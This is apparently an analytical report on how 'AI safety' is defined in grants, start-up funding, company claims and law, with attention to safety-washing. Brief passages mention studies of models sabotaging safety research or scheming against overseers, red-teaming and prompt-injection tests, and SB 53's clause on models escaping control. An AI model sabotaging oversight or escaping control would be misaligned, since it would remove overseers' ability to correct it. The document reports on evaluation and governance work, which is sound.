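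| Coefficient Giving, governance, 2026 | — | Projects that help to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI | Required |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | More than $130 million in preparation | Four areas of "resilience", including model safety | Named in the areas of biology and model safety |

*Request for Proposals* lists a governance call from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) with a deadline of January 2026. It is the only call in the table that makes catastrophic risk a condition. Coefficient Giving also funds work on other effects of AI, but under another name. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises the funder's $10–30 million programme on AI and human health, which gives particular attention to risks and benefits for people in poorer countries. Coefficient Giving filed this programme under global health and wellbeing, although much of the work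 would fit the broad sense of "AI safety" and a funder that wanted its safety budget to look large could have included it.

### What the money went to

The Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. Their projects included one on aligning superintelligent systems with human values, one on how to keep AI's economic impact beneficial, and one on keeping weapons under "meaningful human control" (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

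Eleven of the institute's project summaries give a closer view. Seven fit the narrow sense of "AI safety". Four of these are technical:

- simple models of a system that does not resist correction by its programmers;
- software for studying how a self-improving system could trust its future versions;
- a way to guide a system by predicting what a human operator would have done;
- a method for shaping a machine's values as it learns from experience.

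The other three estimate when human-level AI might arrive, how superintelligence might go wrong, and which safety projects deserve money first. They count only if forecasting and setting priorities are ways of preventing a catastrophe, which most people in the field would accept.

Two more projects fit only the broad sense. One would teach planning software to avoid harmful side effects, and the other would bring together experts on the ethics of driverless cars, drones and similar machines. A one-day summit on AI and the future of work also fits the broad sense if job losses count as a harm from AI systems.

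The eleventh project is the hardest to classify. It concerns program synthesis, in which a user gives a few examples and the computer writes a program to match. Existing tools took requests too literally, so the researchers proposed to make them better at guessing what the user meant. That would make the tools more useful, and a software company might well pay for it. The summary opens by calling "valid behavior" a goal of AI, and "validity" was one of the headings in the institute's call. An uncharitable reader could see a product improvement described in the funder's terms, but applicants normally explain how their work fits a call, and a machine that follows the letter of a request but misses its purpose is a small-scale version of the paperclip problem.

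NSF's first round was quite different. Most of the 11 awards it announced, worth $10.9 million in total, concern robots, vehicles, power systems or general methods for making learning systems safe. The abstract of *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, for example, is about avoiding collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. All 11 fit the broad sense of "AI safety", but only one, a Harvard project on checks and fail-safes for generative AI in the "near and long term", clearly touches the narrow sense. A project at UCLA and Illinois might also qualify because it aims to align AI systems with human values, though it lists bias and discrimination among its targets.

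| | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | NSF, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Awards classified | 11 of 37 | 11 of 11 |
| Fit the narrow sense | 7 | 1 or 2 |
| Fit the broad sense | 9 to 11 | 11 |
| Money in the whole round | $6.5 million | $10.9 million |
| Estimate for the narrow sense | $4.1 million | $1.0–2.0 million |
| Estimate for the broad sense | $5.3–6.5 million | $10.9 million |

Together, the two rounds put roughly $16–17 million into AI safety in the broad sense and $5–6 million in the narrow sense. The estimates treat every award as average in size and assume that the 11 summaries, which come first on the institute's page, resemble the other 26. The awards varied widely. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported receiving $49,310 from the institute, while the largest award was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers*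 (2015). That award took almost a quarter of the money, so reclassifying it would change the estimate more than reclassifying several small ones.

NSF's demand for rigorous evidence may explain why its awards lean so far towards machines that move. An engineer can define a collision mathematically, test for it and sometimes prove that it won't happen under stated conditions, but nobody has a comparably precise definition of losing control of an advanced AI. A project with web pages and a part-time adviser would fail NSF's test, but the test selects for precision, not for concern about catastrophes. The call did allow for such concern, listing systems "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent and welcoming methods for inspecting the internal logic of models.

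None of this looks like safety-washing by the grant winners. Federal News Network reported that the programme would apply to software the safety principles learned from building bridges and airplanes, and the awards match that description. In February 2025 the University of Pennsylvania held a workshop for NSF's grant winners and a wider group of AI safety researchers. The resulting report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), still listed how to define safety for a given application as an open question, which suggests that they were not hiding a change of definition.

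Someone who sees only the funder's accounts is more likely to misunderstand what the money paid for. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme and filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so anyone who added up its grants by category would count the whole $5 million as work on advanced AI. If Open Philanthropy's money were spread evenly over awards like those in the first round, between $0.5 million and $0.9 million would have gone to projects that fit the narrow sense. The grant may still have been sensible, because NSF's stated aim was to create a community of researchers, and some of them might later turn to more capable systems.

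### Adding up the money

An estimate of total AI safety funding depends on whether it goes by the funder's label or by the content of the work. The four programmes with published sums show how much this matters. The OpenAI Foundation has not said how it will divide its $130 million, so the table below assumes that each of its four areas gets a quarter. The table counts biology and model safety as narrow and leaves out cybersecurity, where only some projects would qualify. It also treats all of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas as narrow, which is generous, and applies the first-round shares to NSF's full budget.

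| Millions of dollars | Future of Life Institute | NSF | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI Foundation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that the funder calls safety | 6.5 | 20 | 40 | 32.5 | 99 |
| Work that fits the narrow sense | 4.1 | 1.8–3.6 | 40 | 65 | 111–113 |
| Work that fits the broad sense | 5.3–6.5 | 20 | 40 | 130 | 195–197 |

The broad total is about twice what funders themselves label "AI safety", and even the narrow total is higher than the labelled amount. Some of the labelled money pays for work on cars and robots, while the OpenAI Foundation's money for preventing engineered pandemics does not carry the label. A search for "AI safety" would therefore include work that has little to do with catastrophes and miss work that is closely related to them. People who worry about dilution usually mention only the first error.

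These sums cover programmes announced over 11 years, so they are not an annual budget for the field. They leave out other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, and everything that AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Zaremba calls the companies' spending on model safety substantial. Including that spending would raise the total, but an outsider would have to accept each company's view of which employees work on safety. Counting venture investment in safety start-ups raises similar problems.

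Two errors can inflate a total for AI safety spending even when everyone agrees on what the term covers. One is mixing planned spending with actual payments. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend about $6 million in its first round, announced about $7 million and now reports $6.5 million. The other is counting money twice when one funder passes it to another. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to NSF, about $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute and, according to *Grantmaking*, $12 million to FAR.AI, a safety research organisation that passes it on to other researchers. Adding Open Philanthropy's grants to the budgets of these three programmes would count about $18 million twice.

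The choice of definition could soon matter much more, because the OpenAI Foundation expects to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and life sciences in the years ahead. One per cent of that would be $250 million, more than all four programmes in the table combined.

### Whether reviewers can recognise good proposals

A broad call for proposals does little harm if reviewers can pick out the best ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether they can, although its main aim was to learn whether AI models could do the judging.

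Baig and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question asked what research would help when a defence against prompt injection does well in tests but fails against new attacks. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements with a partner. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

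Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than coin tosses would. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researchers had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that, on the remaining 92 pairs, other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. Because somebody found each of these pairs easy to judge, the study gives little reason to expect agreement on the proposals that trouble a grant panel most. Those are close to the cut-off, where the scores are similar and nobody is sure.

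Real panels have some advantages over these ten reviewers. A commenter on the forum post for *TASTE* worked out that the reviewers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Panels usually take longer and can look at an applicant's record. Proposals from a single model may also resemble one another more than those from 300 different teams. But agreement does not prove that reviewers are right, because people with similar training can share mistaken tastes.

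The study also leaves the question of safety-washing open. Claude wrote every proposal as safety research, and the reviewers judged which were better. The study did not test whether they would notice ordinary capabilities research with an introduction that presented it as safety work. A direct test would give some reviewers a proposal framed as safety research and others the same proposal without that framing, then compare the scores.

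AI models did worse than the researchers. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others did not clearly beat chance. Fable 5 tended to favour proposals that answered the original question well, although the human reviewers had instructions not to focus on this. On 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, it matched the labels 69% of the time. Another commenter objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. One author conceded that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

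With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. A funder that used these models to choose between safety proposals would add a lot of noise to its decisions.

When proposals are hard to judge, a funder can judge people instead. FAR.AI said it could consider only researchers nominated by experts because it had limited capacity to evaluate applications. An opportunist would find it harder to get such a nomination than to give a proposal a safety-themed title. But nominations favour people the field already knows, and relying on them comes close to what Ren and colleagues call "safety by association".

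### What governments did when the word became a liability

If people use the "AI safety" label because it brings them goodwill, we would expect them to drop it when it starts causing them trouble. Government actions in 2025 tested this prediction.

The international summits had already dropped "safety" from their names. The summits after Bletchley were the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In Paris, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

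Days later Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would still test models for dangers such as help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome regulation abroad.

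Both governments dropped the word "safety" but kept a lot of work that fits its narrow sense. The British institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. The study closely fits the narrow sense of "AI safety" because it looks for models working against the people who oversee them. The institute also launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million, in July 2025.

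The British change even moved the institute closer to the narrow sense of "AI safety", since it set aside bias and other topics but kept weapons and control of advanced systems. This fits David Krueger's account, in which opponents attacked "AI safety" by associating it with "wokeness". On that reading, the wider meaning had made the label a disadvantage for people working on catastrophic risk, and they changed the name to protect the work.

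Neither body had restored "safety" to its name by the latest reports. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* still referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in April 2026, and the British body published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on December 1 as the AI Security Institute. The word remains in official use in the title of the International AI Safety Report.

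This is a flawed experiment because the names and the duties changed together, so the new names may partly describe new priorities. The two governments also watch each other, so they are not fully independent cases. Private funders provide a useful comparison. Open Philanthropy was inviting applications for "technical AI safety research" in March 2025, weeks after Britain dropped the word. Many of its applicants wanted to work on safety, and it had no need to please ministers. The label seems to have lost value with governments but kept it with private funders, so a researcher could reasonably describe the same project as "security" in a government bid and "safety" in an application to a foundation.

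### What applicants would have done without the label

Award lists show what researchers did with safety money, but not what they would have proposed under another heading. The lists therefore cannot show how much of the work exists because of the "AI safety" label and how much was only renamed to fit it.

The Future of Life Institute tried to avoid paying for work that would have happened anyway. It told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for NSF, military research agencies or corporate laboratories. Some awards clearly met this aim. Grace's $49,310 award and a smaller grant from another institute paid for a part-time researcher to study when advanced AI might arrive, a subject few others funded in 2015. The program synthesis project is a less clear case, because ordinary computer science funders might have supported it.

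The doubt is greater with NSF's awards, because researchers were studying safe control of robots and vehicles long before the programme opened. NSF also required every proposal's title to begin with "SLES", the programme's initials. A count of safety titles in NSF's records would therefore show a jump in 2023 even if no researcher had changed subject.

Following individual researchers would give better evidence. If an engineer won a grant for safe reinforcement learning in 2019 and a similar one from the new programme in 2023, only the label changed. If the engineer had spent 2019 making robots faster, the money probably drew them into safety work. Tracking rejected applicants would also help, since any who continued the same project under another name would show how little it depended on the label. The Future of Life Institute turned down about 260 teams in 2015, but its list of awards covers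 only the 37 that won.

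## What start-ups, investors and AI companies call safe

Outsiders can sometimes see what followed a company's safety claim by looking at its press releases, funding rounds and share price. This is harder with grant-funded projects, because grant records seldom show what happened to a project after it was labelled as safety work.

### The "safest path to general intelligence"

The 2022 post on safetywashing describes an unnamed start-up that planned to train models to use every API, the interface through which one program operates another. The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence", for two reasons as the post's author understood it. First, the work would involve collecting feedback about people's preferences. Second, people often want AI systems to act in the physical world for them, and a system that can operate all that software can do this more easily.

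The second reason has more to do with usefulness than safety. If satisfying more human wishes counts as progress in alignment, then so does almost any new ability, such as booking a flight instead of only explaining how to book it. The first reason is better, though it applies equally to any popular assistant that asks users to rate its answers. The author, who had seen only the company's website, guessed that the project would do more harm than good.

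The description fits Adept, a start-up that launched in April 2022. In its launch announcement, Adept said it was training a model to use "every software tool and API" and called its product "a practical path to general intelligence that puts people in the driver's seat". The identification is an inference, because the announcement does not use the word "safest".

Adept raised $65 million at its launch and another $350 million in March 2023. Its blog lists twelve posts up to August 2024, mostly about models, products and engineering. Judging by their titles and summaries, none is about alignment, and the closest to safety in any sense is a notice that the company had passed a data security audit.

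In 2024 Amazon licensed Adept's technology and hired its chief executive, David Luan, and other leaders. Luan left less than two years later. By then, three of the other four co-founders who had moved to Amazon had also left, according to GeekWire. Luan wrote that, with general intelligence so close, he would spend all his time "teaching AI systems brand new capabilities". He also said that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab".

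If Adept was the company in the post, this history supports the author's description of it as a capabilities company. It does not show whether teaching models to use software was a safer route than the alternatives. Adept's investors probably knew they were funding capabilities work, since the launch announcement quoted a partner at Greylock, which co-led the first round, praising the company for "pushing the frontier of generally capable models".

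### What safety start-ups sell

Investors now have many more companies to choose from. *AI Safety*, a June 2026 ranking by the market research firm New Market Pitch, lists the start-ups the firm considers most important and their recent funding. The table sorts 13 of them by what they sell, and the last column classifies those products by the two senses of "AI safety".

| Type | What the company does | Latest disclosed round | Sense of "AI safety" |
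|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier development | Builds highly capable models | Anthropic, $30 billion; Safe Superintelligence, about $2 billion | Depends on how it builds them |
| Evaluation | Ranks models, or checks whether a product got worse after a change | LMArena, $150 million; Braintrust, $80 million; Patronus AI, $17 million | Broad at most |
| Interpretability | Examines and steers what happens inside a model | Goodfire, $150 million | Could serve both |
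| Security | Limits what AI agents can reach, or stages attacks on models | Noma, $100 million; WitnessAI, $58 million; HiddenLayer, $50 million; Gray Swan, $40 million; Vijil, $17 million | Mostly broad |
| Compliance | Keeps records and checks them against company policy and the law | Credo AI, $21 million | Broad |
| Content moderation | Detects AI-generated abuse and fraud | Cinder, $41 million | Broad |

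The 11 companies that don't build frontier models raised a total of $724 million in their latest funding rounds. Goodfire and Gray Swan have the clearest connection to catastrophic risk, because Goodfire tries to understand how models work internally and Gray Swan uses about 15,000 hackers to attack systems such as Claude and Gemini. Together they raised $190 million, about a quarter of the total. That share is only a rough guide, because the figures come from a market researcher that chose which companies to include, and the rounds date from 2023 to 2026.

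LMArena, the oddest entry, asks people which of two models' answers they prefer and turns their votes into a public ranking. Ren and colleagues found that scores for pleasing users rise with general capabilities, so a high rank is weak evidence of safety. New Market Pitch includes LMArena because "models are hard to compare", which it counts as one of the failures that safety companies address. By that reasoning, any company that helps people compare models would be a safety company, even if it didn't measure safety.

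New Market Pitch applied the "AI safety" label to LMArena, which may never have asked for it. Nanotechnology directories similarly listed many firms that lacked the technology. New Market Pitch also sells a report on the AI safety market, and a wider category lets it describe a larger market.

Safe Superintelligence uses the word "safe" in its name. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started the company with two others in June 2024 to build AI that is safe and smarter than people. Investors valued it at $5 billion that September. By February 2025 it was raising money at a valuation of more than $30 billion, though it had no revenue, according to Fortune (2025). Two months later it was valued at $32 billion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

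These numbers don't show how much the word "safe" was worth to investors, who might have paid as much for any company started by Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Some backers also had other reasons to invest. Alphabet's cloud business had announced a deal that same week to sell Sutskever's company access to its AI chips, and Nvidia also makes chips.

### The case for making money from safety

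A company with paying customers does not have to apply for grants every year, and it soon learns when its product fails. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their overseers, is trying this approach. In January 2026 it said it would become a public benefit corporation, which has a social purpose as well as a commercial one, and set up a team to build monitoring tools for AI agents. If businesses buy the tools, the income could support research that few of them would pay for directly.

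Commercial relationships can also give safety researchers better access to the most powerful systems. Gray Swan says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform. But a company that tests its customers' models has more reason to avoid upsetting them than a charity or government institute does.

Businesses pay to avoid losses that would fall on them. A bank that loses $10 million a year to callers using cloned voices has good reason to spend a few million on a detector. Pindrop, which sells such detectors, says it has passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue. But the bank has little reason to pay for research on loss of control of AI, because most of the victims of a catastrophe would be other people and its contribution would hardly change the odds. Safety start-ups will therefore tend to move towards tackling fraud, leaks and unreliable products unless regulation or AI developers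 create demand for something else.

Acquisitions can push start-ups the same way. In 2025 Check Point, F5 and Palo Alto Networks each bought a start-up that protected AI systems from attack. The three teams now work for companies whose customers want network security. None of this misleads the customers, and it may make ordinary AI products much safer. But it makes growth in "AI safety" investment a poor measure of growth in work on catastrophic risk.

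The forum post *What just happened?* argues more sweepingly that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade and helped the three leading companies do so "under the banner of safety". As a result, it says, the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Training on human preferences fits this account because it made assistants less harmful and much easier to sell. But the method's inventors could sincerely have wanted to reduce harm, so the example does not prove safety-washing.

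### Competing on safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the fullest defence of building frontier AI for the sake of safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he describes a middle way between leaving the technology to authoritarian governments and building it recklessly. Anthropic would show that a careful company can succeed commercially and so "make safety something on which AI companies compete", which he calls a race to the top.

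The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), explains how the race is supposed to work. Other companies can copy Anthropic's published safety methods, and its responsible practices attract talented people, which puts pressure on competitors. When a recruit joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice.

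Becoming more interested in a practice could mean adopting it or only advertising it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic values, so competitors could get a false idea of what attracts staff. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

Amodei acknowledges that a company can do more to raise others' safety standards if it leads the field, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", thinks this is a bad tradeoff because competitors get drawn into the race on capabilities as well as the one on safety. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can have some of the same influence from second place.

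Dave Karpf objects to Anthropic judging its own speed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower one. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf's objection doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere, because even a sincere executive has to weigh safety against a great deal of money, and outsiders can't see how the executive does it.

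Amodei answers partly by pointing to Anthropic's record. He writes that the company has advocated regulation even when this drew accusations of hype and "regulatory capture" (shaping the rules for one's own benefit), and that it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into a decision.

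### What "most aligned" means

Developers also make safety claims about particular models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) called the model the most robustly aligned the company had released and, Anthropic suspected, the best-aligned frontier model from any developer. In support, Anthropic published scores from Petri, its own automated testing tool, in which one AI model puts another into difficult situations and a third scores how badly the tested model behaves. The announcement also reported how well the model resisted prompt injection, as measured by a test that Gray Swan developed and ran.

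Other researchers can at least partly check a claim like this because Anthropic has released Petri's code. But the claim covers only one set of tests, and Anthropic, which made the claim, also designed the main test. A developer that wanted to emphasise fairness could lead with the bias benchmark BBQ, which appears in some companies' system cards (the reports on testing that developers publish with a new model). Two developers could then each claim to have the safest model while reporting accurate scores.

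A model can also be "more aligned" than the last one and still cause more harm. Suppose the old model does something unsafe once in 1,000 tasks and the new one once in 2,000. If customers trust the new model with five times as many tasks, it will take two and a half times as many unsafe actions. Announcing that the new model is "more aligned" would be accurate, but readers would be wrong to conclude that the overall danger had fallen.

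Scorecards by outsiders avoid one of these problems, because the companies do not choose the questions. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2015 grants. In its two 2025 editions, the highest overall grade was a C+, and no company got more than a D for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people. The institute campaigns for limits on AI development, so a company might fairly object that the institute is not neutral. But the index grades catastrophic risk separately, so a company cannot make up for a poor plan there with good marks for privacy.

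### What Anthropic's delay cost

An action can be better evidence of commitment than an announcement if an uncommitted company would lose too much by copying it. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Amodei would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

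Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It had already paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters for detecting misuse were not good enough, and restricted its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei calling these "costly delays".

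Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is half its lead. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. They had been trading for less than two weeks, and other news may have moved them, but shareholders evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. If investors reward such delays, a company that cares only about its share price will start announcing them too. Still, Anthropic could not have counted on that reaction when it decided to delay.

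A sacrifice by the company may also bring little benefit to everyone else. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the benefit of Anthropic's pretraining delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

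A second measure fared better. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

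| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI matches the best human AI researchers | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
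| 60–90-day wait | AI matches the best human AI researchers | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A wait can delay a milestone by more than its own length because it applies to each new AI model. The delays do not add up to years because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures all come from one model of a process nobody has observed, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

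These figures also measure only how much later dangerous systems would arrive. If the reassigned employees find a better way to detect a deceptive model, or stop a foreign government from stealing one, the six weeks could be worth far more than two days, though nobody outside Anthropic can assess that yet.

Critics who want much more caution were unimpressed. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that the 14-day offer was so inadequate it nearly left him speechless. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. The two sides disagree more about how large the danger is than about whether Anthropic did something, and that affects whether they see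 six weeks as generous or trivial.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, had made a more practical complaint in September, after earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions. A company that sets its own delay can also end it, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it used the time well.

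### What outside evaluators saw

Anthropic has allowed some outside checks. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had staff at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

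METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up. The finding was awkward for a company calling for slower progress, so inviting METR in would have been risky if Anthropic had wanted only a flattering endorsement.

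However, readers cannot check the finding themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. That is both a real safety concern and a commercial one, and either would lead to the same redactions.

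The agreement limited how far Anthropic could exploit this. METR could disclose that there were redactions, describe the missing evidence in general terms, and tell readers when a conclusion depended on it. It could also freely share its main conclusions about risk. The public has to trust METR's judgement, which is better than trusting Anthropic's.

The arrangement also allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August 2026 the company published a report on the risks of its models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed "plausible".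 From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and that the company was unsure whether the true figure was above or below that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

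This is one of the few cases in which an outsider has been able to compare a company's public safety claim with its private view. The public claim was slightly more favourable to the company. The difference came to light because Anthropic let METR read the private report, which is a reason to hesitate before calling it safety-washing. Companies that don't give evaluators this access may have larger gaps that nobody sees.

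### Promises, lawsuits and SB 53

The White House has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. In late September 2026 President Trump hosted AI executives for the signing of a safety pact that he described as "almost a constitution". The pact has no penalties, so a careless company can sign it about as easily as a careful one. Two weeks after the signing, founders and venture capitalists at San Francisco's Tech Week were celebrating the administration's reluctance to regulate, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026).

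On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replies that its protections for different age groups lead the industry. The states are using the broad sense of "AI safety", so they could win without showing that ChatGPT poses any risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could not defend itself by citing its research on superintelligence.

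The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could be expensive and could change how it designs its models.

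The commission can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. In this respect, its test resembles this report's definition of safety-washing. But a subpoena is a demand for information and the states' complaints are allegations, so neither is a finding that a company did anything wrong.

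California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a law against safety-washing in the narrow sense. It forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how the developers manage it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

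The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A false claim that a chatbot is good for teenagers would normally fall outside this part of the law, even if it harmed many of them.

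SB 53 also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, which makes it narrower than the commission's test. Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" shows how difficult a borderline case could be. A prosecutor would have to show that leaving out the uncertainty misled people about catastrophic risk, while the company could reply that the phrase matched its best estimate and that METR had agreed the risk was low. Without access to the private report, the prosecutor might not know there was anything to investigate.

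## What published research counts as safety

Conference papers are public, and several teams have counted the ones about AI safety. Each team had to decide what to count. In the most detailed data, the share of safety papers that concern catastrophes could be about 1% or more than 40%, depending on which topics qualify.

### A count of 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, collected the titles and abstracts of papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning, three language processing, and three ethics and society. After dropping 54 papers without usable abstracts, they had 69,290 papers.

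They sorted the papers with language models because keywords can mislead. "Alignment", for example, can also mean lining up two images. The sorting had two stages:

1. A cheap model assigned every paper to one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. When in doubt it had to choose safety or ethics, because nobody would look again at the papers it dropped. It put 3,172 papers in the safety class.
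2. A second model, with much longer instructions, judged how central safety was to each of these. It removed the papers in which safety was only a side note, which left 2,182, and gave each remaining paper a main topic.

Silva and Oduro used "safety" to mean aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control, which is close to the narrow sense of "AI safety". They chose this definition because it matches the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies. They classed work on making an ordinary image classifier more robust as reliability.

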